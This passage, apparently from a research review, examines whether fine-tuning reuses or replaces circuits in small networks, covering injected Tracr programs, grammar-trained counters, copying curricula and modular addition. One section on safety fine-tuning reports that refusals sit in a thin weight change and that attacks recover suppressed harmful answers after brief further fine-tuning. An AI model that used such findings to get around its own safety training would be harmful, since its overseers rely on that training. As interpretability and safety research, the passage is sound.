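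- A cross-entropy loss rewards the right answer to the task.
- An algorithm loss compares the projected residual stream with the compiled model's after each of the compiled model's layers. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over the layers.
- A Kullback–Leibler loss on ordinary web text keeps GPT-2's predictions close to what they were before.

With these losses alone, GPT-2 could carry the program's variables without using them. To prevent this, Vergara-Browne and Soto split the residual stream after the last matched layer into the part that the projection reads and the remainder, then swapped the remainder with that of another example in the batch. Later layers could then get reliable information about the current example only from the part that holds the program's variables.

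The experiments used three programs. The first recognises Shuffle-Dyck, a language in which each type of bracket must balance but different types may cross, so "[(])" is valid. The second counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and the third adds two numbers. On new examples like those in training, the injected models scored 99.9%, 99.2% and 95.0% respectively. The original GPT-2 scored at most 0.1% on any task. GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning (the same training without the algorithm loss or the swapping) scored at least 99.7% on all three. Injecting the programs barely changed GPT-2's performance on ordinary text.

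Vergara-Browne and Soto then tested inputs unlike those in training. An injected model that ran the compiled program should solve every case the program can solve. The program can solve only some of the tests, as the table shows.

| Task | Test | Can the compiled program solve it? | Tracr-Injection | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Balanced string with its last bracket removed | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
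| Brackets | Up to three times the training length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | A new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Counting | Only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Up to three times the training length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting | Every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Addition | Carrying across every digit, as in 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition | Four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
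| Addition | Decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bracket results are weaker evidence of a more symbolic mechanism than Vergara-Browne and Soto took them to be. Two of the three are for strings that the compiled program itself cannot handle, so the right answers there did not come simply from a copy of that program. The third test contains only unbalanced strings, so a model that leaned towards answering "no" would do well on it.

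Counting is the clearest failure. The program ignores y, so replacing y with z should make no difference, but it cut the injected model's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%. The model had evidently learned something that matched the program on strings of x's and y's but depended on features the program never uses. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in much the same way, which suggests the injection did little to change how GPT-2 counted.

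### What "known" means for an injected program

These failures matter more when a model is fine-tuned than when it is used only on its training task. A researcher might fine-tune the injected counter to count y's, find that the old variables no longer predict its answers, and conclude that fine-tuning replaced the program, when the model may never have run it. Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from the training data.

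Some evidence suggests that the variables matter on familiar inputs. For the bracket task, adding noise to the directions that hold the program's variables hurt performance more than adding the same amount to random directions. This shows that the model uses something in those directions, but not that each variable has the role the program gives it. Swapping a single variable between two inputs, as IIT does, would be a more specific test. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest distilling the program's causal structure in this way as future work.

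The method also provides little evidence about which components do the computing. The algorithm loss specifies what the residual stream should contain after a layer, but GPT-2 can use any of that layer's heads and its MLP to put it there. The projection's learning rate is also 100 times GPT-2's, so part of the match may come from the projection finding information that GPT-2 already had, much as a linear probe does. An injected model therefore provides a testable hypothesis about its variables inside a real language model, but its circuit is much less well established than that of an SIIT model, which is tiny.

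### What to recheck after fine-tuning

A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no study that fine-tunes an SIIT-trained or Tracr-injected model on a new task. The closest studies look for circuits in naturally trained models. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five mathematical tasks with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. It searched for a circuit at each of ten checkpoints and found faithfulness above 80% at nearly all of them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* fine-tuned GPT-2 small to complete a range of years with a later year, and found a circuit much like the original. On the paper's measure, the circuit alone scored 84% and the full fine-tuned model scored 95%. Without a planted circuit to compare against, it is hard to tell whether the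 11-point gap came from parts of the old mechanism that the search missed or from something new.

The evaluator can answer that question for an SIIT model only after repeating the checks that established the circuit. Keeping the original losses during fine-tuning would not help, because they would force the model to reuse its circuit and so determine the outcome being forecast.

Before fine-tuning starts, evaluators should swap the activations of the unassigned components on inputs from the new task, which the strictness loss never covered, and record any effect. They should also ablate these components together, once with average activations and once with zeros, because a constant contribution or a backup that was present from the start could otherwise look like a product of fine-tuning.

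A control run can show how much the circuit drifts just because the constraints were removed. The evaluator continues training a copy of the model on the old task with only the behaviour loss, for as many steps and at the same learning rate as the fine-tuning run. If an unassigned head starts to affect the answer in this copy too, the same change in the fine-tuned model is poor evidence that the new task caused it.

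After fine-tuning, the evaluator needs a new program to compare the swaps against, because the old one no longer gives the right answers. For a counter that has moved from a to b, the natural choice is to replace `is_a` with `is_b` and keep everything else. If the assigned components pass swaps against this program, and the unassigned ones still have no effect singly or together, the model has kept its circuit at the level of heads and MLPs. If the assigned components fail, the evaluator should try other programs before concluding that fine-tuning replaced the circuit. For example, the add-one shortcut still uses `is_a`, so a model that had learned it would fail swaps against `is_b` even though it had reused its circuit.

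An injected model needs an additional check after fine-tuning because Vergara-Browne and Soto fitted its projection to GPT-2 as it was during injection. Fine-tuning might move the variables to directions that the old projection misses. The evaluator can fit a new projection to the fine-tuned model and, as a control, another to the original GPT-2, since a flexible enough projection may find the variables even in a model that never received the program. If the new projection recovers the variables much better than the control does, the evaluator can swap them one at a time to test whether the answers still depend on them.

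## Grammar-generated languages and the counting experiments

Researchers who compile a program into a network, or train a network to match a program, know the circuit before fine-tuning, but neither method shows how a model's training history affects what fine-tuning does to it. To study that, researchers generate the training data themselves and train an ordinary transformer on it. They don't know the circuit in advance, but they can control how much training the model gets on each skill. Jain and colleagues used this method for the main experiment of their 2023 study, which also included the compiled counter and gave the wrapper its name.

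### How a grammar generates strings

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. In this tiny example, each symbol on the left has two possible replacements, each with a probability of 1/2:

```
S  →  X Y   or   Y X
X  →  a b   or   c a
Y  →  b c   or   a a
```

Generation starts with S and continues until only lower-case letters remain. Suppose S becomes Y X, then Y becomes a a, and X becomes c a. The result is the string aaca, which has probability 1/8 because each of the three choices had probability 1/2. The grammar is "context-free" because the options for X don't depend on the symbols next to it.

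This grammar can produce only 8 of the 81 possible four-letter strings of a, b and c. After aa, the next letter is a or c with equal probability, and after aac it is always a. A network has to learn regularities like these to predict the next letter.

Jain and colleagues adapted a larger grammar that also uses a, b and c and has two options at each step. They took a random stretch of 250 letters from each generated string so that letters common at the start would not dominate.

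The researchers put tokens in front of each string to name a task family, such as counting, and an operand, such as the letter a. Another token gives a number, which for counting is how many positions to cover, and a marker after the string requests the answer. For the string aaca, the count is 3 if the operand is a and 1 if it is c. The same string can therefore appear in many tasks without giving the model contradictory training examples.

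The model learned five task families:

- counting a letter in the last 40 positions
- counting a pair of letters, such as aa, in the same stretch
- finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence
- finding the position of a pair's sixth occurrence
- reporting the letter 40 places from the end

All five were equally common in pretraining, but the researchers could make some operands much rarer than others. A model trained millions of times to count *a* but rarely to count *b* is a different starting point for fine-tuning from one trained often on both, even though the two have the same architecture and have seen the same kind of strings.

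### Capability and relevance

The study's definition of a capability separates the part of an input that identifies the task from the part that holds the data. A model has a capability if, for every input that identifies the task, a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answer. A model can have the capability to count occurrences of *a* even if its final answers are wrong, as long as the count can be read linearly from one of its layers. A capability is defined only over a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

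This is a weaker requirement than reuse, since a network could keep a readable count of a that none of its later layers use.

A pretrained capability that computes f is relevant to a new task if fine-tuning can add a step g so that g(f(x)) is right on every fine-tuning example. It is strongly relevant if g(f(x)) is also right on every other input the task could include, and weakly relevant otherwise. In the counting experiment, f counts occurrences of a and g adds one, so f is only weakly relevant to counting b when every fine-tuning string has the planted pattern. If a model can already count b, that capability is strongly relevant and no added step is needed.

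The experiments use these labels more loosely than the definition allows. If only 80% of the fine-tuning strings have the planted pattern, adding one fails on the other 20%, so the capability to count a is not even weakly relevant under the definition. Jain and colleagues instead call it weakly relevant if b was rare in pretraining and strongly relevant if b was common. A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by measuring how well the model counts b before fine-tuning.

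### The fine-tuning grid

The model was a transformer with about 3 million parameters, arranged in six blocks with six attention heads each. Jain and colleagues pretrained it for up to 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to do nothing but count b. They varied three things:

- **Frequency of the target letter.** In pretraining, the operand was a, b or c with probabilities of 99.9%, 0.1% and 0%, or 90%, 10% and 0%, or 50%, 30% and 20%.
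- **Planted pattern.** In 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the fine-tuning strings, the count of b was exactly one more than the count of a.
- **Learning rate.** The main text describes two rates, 10 and 100 times lower than the average pretraining rate. The appendix lists them as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, against a pretraining peak of 10⁻³, and adds a higher rate of 10⁻⁴. Anyone repeating the study should copy the absolute values.

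The table gives the percentage of correct b-counts after fine-tuning, on test strings without the planted pattern, for models with 200,000 steps of pretraining.

| Learning rate | Frequency of b in pretraining | 0% planted | 50% planted | 80% planted | 100% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 99.8 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 30% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.6 |
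| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 51.8 | 23.7 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 30.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30% | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 73.9 |

When b was rare in pretraining, the model counted it correctly only 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning. At the higher learning rate, it then learned the task unless every string had the pattern. At the lower rate, it mostly failed to learn. Models that had more practice counting b in pretraining already did so with 99.9% accuracy, and having the pattern in 80% of the strings did not mislead them.

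More surprisingly, the last column shows that even models that could already count b lost the ability when every fine-tuning string had the pattern. With b at 10% and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 58.3% after 1,000 steps and to 3.6% after 10,000, while accuracy on strings with the pattern was 100%. Having a strongly relevant capability therefore did not guarantee that the model would keep using it. One possible reason is that training still had errors to correct, since the researchers planted the pattern by adding extra b's and the pretrained models seem to have counted slightly less accurately on such strings. The study does not test this explanation.

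The length of pretraining also mattered. With b at 10%, a model pretrained for 50,000 steps counted b correctly 15.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a model pretrained for 200,000. After fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ without the pattern, the model with shorter pretraining reached 56.8% and the one with longer pretraining 99.5%. A forecaster who knew only how often b appeared in pretraining would miss this difference. Finding a letter's sixth occurrence gave broadly the same results as counting.

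### Evidence that the old count survives

Fine-tuning often appeared to destroy the ability to count *a*. With *b* at 0.1% and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, accuracy on the old task ended between 7% and 18%, regardless of the share of strings with the pattern. Jain and colleagues used three methods to test whether the ability was really gone.

The first was pruning. They scored neurons by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss on the old task, then removed the highest-scoring neurons, whose removal should help that task most. In models that had rarely seen b and had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and accuracy on b fell correspondingly. This is the result a wrapper should produce, since it is a small addition whose removal exposes the computation underneath. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ they found a wrapper only when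 every fine-tuning string had the pattern, while at 10⁻⁶ they found one whatever the proportion of strings with the pattern.

They also trained linear probes on the output of each of the six blocks. In most conditions the probes could still read the count of a, and their accuracy rose through the blocks much as it did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped noticeably only when b had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was the higher of the two.

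Finally, they used reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again, at a lower learning rate than before. The model relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A control model that had been pretrained to count b and had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps, and learned to do so only at the larger learning rate.

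The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, and it comes from the models whose behaviour is hardest to explain without a wrapper. The old ability gave these models a head start, but a much smaller one than the models with more practice at b had. Within this group, models recovered faster if their fine-tuning data had contained the pattern, which fits the idea that the pattern encourages a wrapper.

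Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old ability deliberately by training the model to answer with the count of b when asked for the count of a. Reverse fine-tuning brought back the right answers about as quickly as in the ordinary case, and probes could still read the count of a.

In another variant, three different tokens all meant "count". In pretraining, one appeared with every letter and the other two only with a. After fine-tuning to count b with the first token, the model could no longer count a when prompted with that token. If b had been common enough in pretraining, the model still counted a perfectly when prompted with either of the other tokens, so fine-tuning had not removed the computation for counting a.

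### The compiled models

The study's second arm started from the two compiled programs, the a-counter and the one that finds the fifth-largest letter. Fine-tuning trained the first to count b and the second to find the letter at a different rank. In the rank task, the planted pattern was a fixed distance in the alphabet between the old answer and the new one. Here is how often the fine-tuned models were right on strings without the pattern, in per cent:

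| Learning rate | Counting, 0% planted | Counting, 100% planted | Rank, 0% planted | Rank, 100% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 100 | 0.7 | 99.3 | 37.8 |
| 10⁻² | 98.8 | 0.2 | 52.6 | 14.4 |
| 10⁻³ | 27.2 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 14.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28.7 | 0.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 |

The counter's attention shifted only at the two higher rates, and the size of the shift depended on the planted pattern. At 10⁻², attention to b fell as the share of strings with the pattern rose, and was almost zero when every string had it. Accuracy at this rate was 97.0% with the pattern in 80% of the strings and 39.3% with it in 90%.

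Even when the fine-tuning strings lacked the pattern, the counter fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻² attended to b as well as a. Reverse fine-tuning at only 10⁻⁴ restored the old behaviour. Fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ distorted the old attention pattern, and reverse fine-tuning at 10⁻³ failed to restore it, which is the study's clearest case of a lost circuit. When every string had the pattern, attention stayed on a even at high learning rates, and removing a single weight from the fine-tuned models raised their accuracy at counting a by more than 60%.

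The rank program behaved differently. Its first block sorts the letters and its third reads off the one at the required rank, so the smallest solution keeps the sorting and changes the reading. Fine-tuning produced this solution only at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴. It did so even when every training string had the pattern, and a wrapper that shifted the old answer by a fixed distance would also have fitted the data. Higher rates damaged the sorting step.

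Jain and colleagues blame that damage for the poor performance at higher rates, but the model trained at 10⁻¹ reached 99.3% on strings without the pattern, so it must have learned another way to answer. That method was narrow, because the model scored only 34.5% on strings with the pattern. A forecast that small learning rates lead to wrappers and large ones to new mechanisms would have done well on the counter, but it would have missed that the lowest rate produced a general solution from the old circuit on the rank program.

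### Children's stories

The third arm used 91-million-parameter language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction listing features such as a twist or a bad ending. Jain and colleagues tried three ways of fine-tuning the models to stop writing twists. The first left out stories with twists. The second also relabelled another feature, foreshadowing, as a twist. The last added the request for a twist to stories that had none.

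They then trained the models again on stories with twists. The control's pretraining data had contained no twists. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was 92% accurate on held-out stories, judged whether each new story had a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Twists left out, requests added to other stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
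| Twists left out, foreshadowing relabelled | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

These figures are for the higher of two learning rates. The fine-tuned models recovered faster than the control, which caught up by 3,000 steps on this measure but never matched their loss on stories with twists. Probes found only slightly less information about twists in the fine-tuned models than in the original one. The percentages fluctuate, and nearly all are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories. The speed of recovery is good evidence that the models retained something useful, but it can't show which circuit they retained, because nobody knew the original circuit.

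### What separated reuse from replacement

In the counting experiments, the outcome depended most on whether the fine-tuning data contained any exceptions to the pattern. Without exceptions, models usually took the shortcut, even if they could already count b. When at least 20% of the strings were exceptions, grammar-trained models that could already count b kept doing so. Those that couldn't had to learn to count it, and they learned much better at the higher exception rate.

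The study is less clear about where the new answers came from. Its main conclusion, that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities, is about whether the old ability survives. The old ability can survive even if a new circuit produces the answers, because a bypass leaves the old circuit in the weights. When the model that had rarely seen b learned to count it with 99.8% accuracy, it might have redirected its circuit for a or built another. Probes and reverse fine-tuning on the old task can't distinguish these possibilities. The shortcut models are the safest examples of reuse, since their wrong answers on strings without the pattern, the pruning results and, in the compiled counter, the attention on a all support this.

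Jain and colleagues did not forecast these results. They set out three possible explanations (a small transformation of an old capability, its deletion, or greater use of another one), but did not publish a prediction for each condition or assign probabilities. They say the pruning and reverse fine-tuning analysis helped them refine their hypotheses, so the explanation developed alongside the results. The grid shows which conditions a forecaster should ask about, but a rule that fits it is still untested on new cases.

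### From wrappers to refusals

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, applied the grammar approach to models that learn to refuse harmful requests. Their grammar again generates strings, but each task token now stands for a one-to-one substitution of symbols, and the model applies two substitutions in turn. Whether a request counts as unsafe depends on the combination of task and string, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". To create this dependence, they split the symbols at one level of the grammar into two groups and gave each group its own mix of safe and unsafe tasks. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" token and to carry out safe ones as before.

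They compared supervised training on the desired answers, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and unlearning, which also penalises the unwanted answer. With all three methods, the model's activations formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, especially in later layers, and the stronger methods pushed the clusters further apart.

They then looked at how the first MLP matrix had changed in each of the last two blocks. The change wrote mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used, and it had a large effect on unsafe inputs but almost none on safe ones. Adding more of the change to the original weights moved the two clusters further apart. Adding more than the full change made the supervised model refuse more reliably while preserving its performance on safe requests.

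This extends the wrapper idea from a step applied to every input, such as adding one, to a step applied only to some. An evaluator who tested such a model only on safe inputs would conclude that fine-tuning had done almost nothing. The scaling experiment is good evidence that the change in weights causes the refusals, but it doesn't test whether the answers to safe requests still come from the pretrained circuit. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But those models also had other training after pretraining, so comparing them with their pretrained versions can't isolate the effect of safety training.

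Work on larger language models also gives some evidence, though less direct, that fine-tuning leaves much of the old computation in place. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that only chooses which pretrained weights to set to zero, within one set of weights in each block. At the largest scale tested in each setting, it matched full fine-tuning on reasoning, domain knowledge and tool use, so the existing weights contained enough to solve the new tasks. But deleting connections can also change how the remaining parts work together, so this result doesn't show that the old circuits survived. It also doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning finds the same solution.

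*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tests a method meant to make a model forget everything outside a chosen domain. After further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples, the success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful answers rose to about 40%. The paper concludes that the method suppressed the harmful capabilities without fully erasing them.

### How long the old mechanism lasts

The most important qualification to the wrapper result concerns time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a grammar in which every symbol expands into two others over four levels, producing strings of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, or synonyms. After pretraining, they deleted three of the six and fine-tuned the model on strings that used only the other three.

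The deleted expansions soon fell from about half of the model's choices to almost none. But when one appeared earlier in a string, the model still predicted what came next nearly as well as possible, and it represented the expansion internally almost the same way as a permitted synonym. The representations diverged and the predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate η. Luo and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. In t steps, a weight moves about ηt if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about η√t if their directions are random. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. The behaviour changed in a number of steps proportional to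 1/η, and the representations in a number proportional to 1/η². This suggests that training actively suppresses the old behaviour, while random drift slowly erodes the representations that support it.

To check this, they changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already unlikely enough. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay, while weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, could speed it up.

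A similar separation appeared in an eight-layer transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Retraining on French restored the language immediately if it began early, and worked much less well if it began after the representations had deteriorated. In two small code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the separation appeared only in some cases.

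If the same scaling holds for the counting experiments, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 10 would delay suppression tenfold but erosion a hundredfold. The old count would then be especially likely to survive a 10,000-step run at a low rate, though a much longer run might eventually erase it. This is an extrapolation, and the 1/η² rule may not apply to the compiled counters, because Luo and colleagues mostly narrowed the set of permitted strings instead of teaching new answers, and the counters used an optimiser without Adam's fixed step size. Luo and colleagues also measured representations, not circuits. A forecast that the old mechanism will survive fine-tuning should still state the number of steps as well as the learning rate, because the outcome may differ between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000.

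## Small tasks whose learned solution can be checked

Grammar-generated languages let researchers control what a model is trained on, but a model that has learned five task families is hard to analyse. When the task is as small as copying one token or adding two numbers, researchers can find and test the learned circuit. They must do this for each trained model, because networks that learn the same task equally well often use different circuits.

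In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right. The researchers then searched every possible set of hidden units for the smallest that met their threshold for carrying the answer. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They also tested five language models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. At a strict threshold, some needed two attention heads for indirect object identification and others needed three, although all were at least 98.9% accurate.

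A circuit that passes the tests may not be the only one that does. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a small transformer's solution head by head, but could identify only a minimal sufficient circuit because other heads did some of the same work. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several explanations that fitted the same small network computing a logic gate, even when the network had random weights and computed the gate by luck. A "known" circuit in a trained network is therefore one that has passed particular tests, and a forecast should name those tests.

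### Two copying tasks in a different order

The copying study, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, used a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. Each input shows four strings of five tokens, each followed by its answer, and then a fifth string with no answer. Within each input, the answer is either always the first token of the string or always the last, so the model has to work out the rule from the four examples and apply it to the fifth string.

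The researchers varied only the proportions of the two tasks during pretraining. The imbalanced schedule started with 90% copy-last and moved steadily to an even split, while the balanced schedule used an even split throughout. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced schedule generalised to new sequences, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced schedule reached 90% accuracy. The other 78 apparently memorised much of the training set. Starting with copy-first instead gave equivalent results.

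To compare the circuits, the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average. For the balanced schedule, they used only the 22 networks that had generalised.

| Schedule | Copy-first accuracy after ablation | Copy-last accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.06% | 99.1% |

The balanced networks needed this layer for both tasks, and the imbalanced ones needed it only for copy-first. In both rows the figures add up to roughly 100%, as they would if the damaged network still copied one of the two tokens but no longer responded to the rule. If so, an imbalanced network copies the last token by default, and its second attention layer overrides that when the examples call for the first token. This interpretation goes beyond what the researchers claim.

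The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to answer one task with a refusal token and keep performing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The imbalanced networks rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep performing, while the balanced ones often did, especially early in fine-tuning.

Activation patching on the fine-tuned networks suggests why. The researchers copied activations from a sequence that the network refused into a matching one that it answered, to see whether it would then refuse. In balanced networks, patching the keys of the second attention layer triggered refusal and patching the second MLP had no effect, just as the keys alone had carried both tasks before fine-tuning. In imbalanced networks, the keys, values and MLP all contributed. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning built refusal on the existing circuit rather than simply changing the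 readout.

This is evidence that fine-tuning reused the old circuit, but only at the level of layers. A two-layer network has few other places to implement a refusal, so some overlap with the old circuit was likely whatever fine-tuning did. In the imbalanced networks, the values had not been a main route for either task before fine-tuning, so part of that mechanism may be new. Patching individual heads could test this.

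Across a range of training settings, networks with more specialised circuits refused the wrong task less often. This held even in the rare settings where a balanced schedule produced such circuits. A forecaster who has seen the ablation results should therefore do better than one who knows only the training schedule. Good questions for the forecaster would be how often a network will refuse the kept task after a given number of steps, and whether patching its second MLP will trigger a refusal.

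### Rules in a made-up language

A second experiment in the same study used a made-up language of short personal profiles. A grammar fixes the form of each sentence, and rules make some details depend on others. For example, if the name is Bob, the job must be builder. If several rules match, only the one with the highest priority applies.

Some of the pretraining sentences broke the rules. Their share stayed at 40% in the balanced schedule and rose from 5% to 80% in the imbalanced one, so that both kinds of model were trained on about the same number of violations. Fine-tuning then used only sentences that obeyed the rules.

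Afterwards, both kinds of model almost never broke a rule when they wrote sentences freely. A harder test used 250 prompts that each triggered a rule and stopped just before the word that the rule determined. On these prompts, the balanced models gave noticeably more probability to words that broke the rule than the other kind did.

The imbalanced models also depended more on attention in the first layer. Blocking attention from the last token to the word that triggered the rule (such as "Bob") increased rule-breaking in both kinds of model, but more in the imbalanced ones. The imbalanced models' predictions also changed more when the first attention layer's output was copied from a sentence that triggered a rule into one that didn't.

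The researchers made these attention measurements after fine-tuning, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning built the attention route or it was already there. Someone who repeated the experiment could run the same tests before fine-tuning and ask forecasters whether blocking the first-layer attention will still matter afterwards. Forecasters could also predict how large the gap between free writing and the targeted prompts will be.

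### Adding numbers as angles

In the copying tasks, training history changed which layers did the copying. With modular addition, researchers can keep the algorithm roughly fixed while changing how many neurons carry it out.

Modular addition wraps around like a clock. For example, 20 + 15 is 4 modulo 31, because 35 is 4 more than 31. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* learn it through grokking, meaning they fit the training examples early but get new ones right only much later.

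The networks place each number on a circle with 31 equal steps and add the angles. A step is about 11.6°, so 20 sits at 232° and 15 at 174°. The sum, 406°, points in the same direction as 46°, which is the angle for 4. The networks then score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum.

With only one circle, the right answer would score barely higher than an answer one step away, which scores 0.98, so the network uses several frequencies. At frequency 5, each step covers five times the angle, so an answer one step away scores only 0.53, but another wrong answer, six steps away, now scores 0.98. Only the right answer scores well at every frequency, so the network adds up each answer's scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

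The researchers checked this account in several ways. A network with only the eight strongest of its 15 frequencies got 97% of new sums right, compared with 58% for eight frequencies chosen at random. The cosine formula, fitted to the training examples, was right on every new sum. The researchers also ruled out a known alternative, the "pizza" algorithm, whose scores also depend on the difference between the two inputs.

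However, the formula explained only 57% of the variation in the output scores of a network with ordinary training. Nobody has described what the rest consists of. It differed a good deal between random seeds, so there is little sign of a second algorithm that all the networks share.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews studies in which small changes to the training settings or starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms for modular addition. On a related family of tasks, networks trained from different seeds all used the same general algorithm but applied it to different internal representations.

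### From 154 neurons to 254

The addition network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. To measure how many neurons in the first layer take part, the researchers computed (Σa)²/Σa², where *a* is the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. The result is 256 if all neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights.

Ordinary training with the Adam optimiser gave about 154, and some 84 neurons had almost no outgoing weight. The cause is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, so a neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large enough relative to that pull. Rescaling the gradients to the same size for every neuron in the layer raised the count to 254. The networks had the same starting weights and training data, and passed the same checks on the algorithm. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

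The circuit can also spread without any new task. After networks had learned addition in the ordinary way, the researchers switched to the equalised gradients. Within 300 epochs (passes through the data), the count was above 95% of the layer, and accuracy stayed above 98%. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining, some of the change in its circuit may come from the optimiser alone. The evaluator could check for this with a control run on the old task using the new optimiser.

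The measured size of the circuit also depends on the method. Removing neurons one at a time, always the one whose loss did the least harm, left about 70 in the ordinary network and 155 in the equalised one before accuracy fell below 95%. Removing the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first left 88 and 215.

### Fine-tuning the adder

Networks with the concentrated circuit learned subtraction more than twice as fast as those with the distributed one. A second set of runs covered more tasks and included concentrated networks from which the researchers had removed the nearly unused neurons. Removing these neurons hardly affected addition. The table shows how many epochs each network took to reach 90% accuracy on the new task.

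| New task (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Concentrated, unused neurons removed | Distributed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| b − a | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| A fixed shuffle of the answers to a + b | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

The third and fourth tasks need only a new readout to relabel the sum, which the hidden layers already hold. All the pretrained networks learned these tasks 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than new networks, and concentration gave no consistent advantage. Reuse of the old circuit is the natural explanation, though the researchers did not ablate the circuit afterwards to confirm it.

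For subtraction, by contrast, removing the unused neurons eliminated about two thirds of the concentrated network's lead over the distributed one, which suggests that fine-tuning built part of the new computation in the unused neurons. A smaller change was possible. Since a − b is the same as a + (−b), a network that adds will subtract if the weights that read b are reordered so that each b is treated as −b, which leaves every hidden neuron in place. Training therefore won't necessarily find a small change that reuses the old circuit, even when one exists.

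Multiplication, which does not share addition's frequencies, took longer to learn after pretraining than from scratch, so a forecast that pretraining on arithmetic helps with any arithmetic task would have been wrong.

The neuron count alone is also not enough to predict adaptation. In another experiment, the researchers forced the outgoing weights into a pattern that gave the same count as ordinary training but left no neuron nearly unused. These networks took 740 epochs to learn subtraction, while the ordinary ones took 464. Forecasters therefore also need to know how many neurons are nearly unused.

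The evaluator could also list the neurons that are idle before fine-tuning and ask how much ablating them afterwards will reduce accuracy on subtraction. This would directly test whether the new answers come from a newly built circuit. The researchers deleted the neurons before fine-tuning, which shows only that the neurons speed up learning.

### Features planted in a linear network

Researchers found the circuits for copying and addition by experiment, but in a simpler network they can derive the result of fine-tuning mathematically in advance. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) studies diagonal linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. The researchers set the mechanism by choosing which features have non-zero coefficients in the task.

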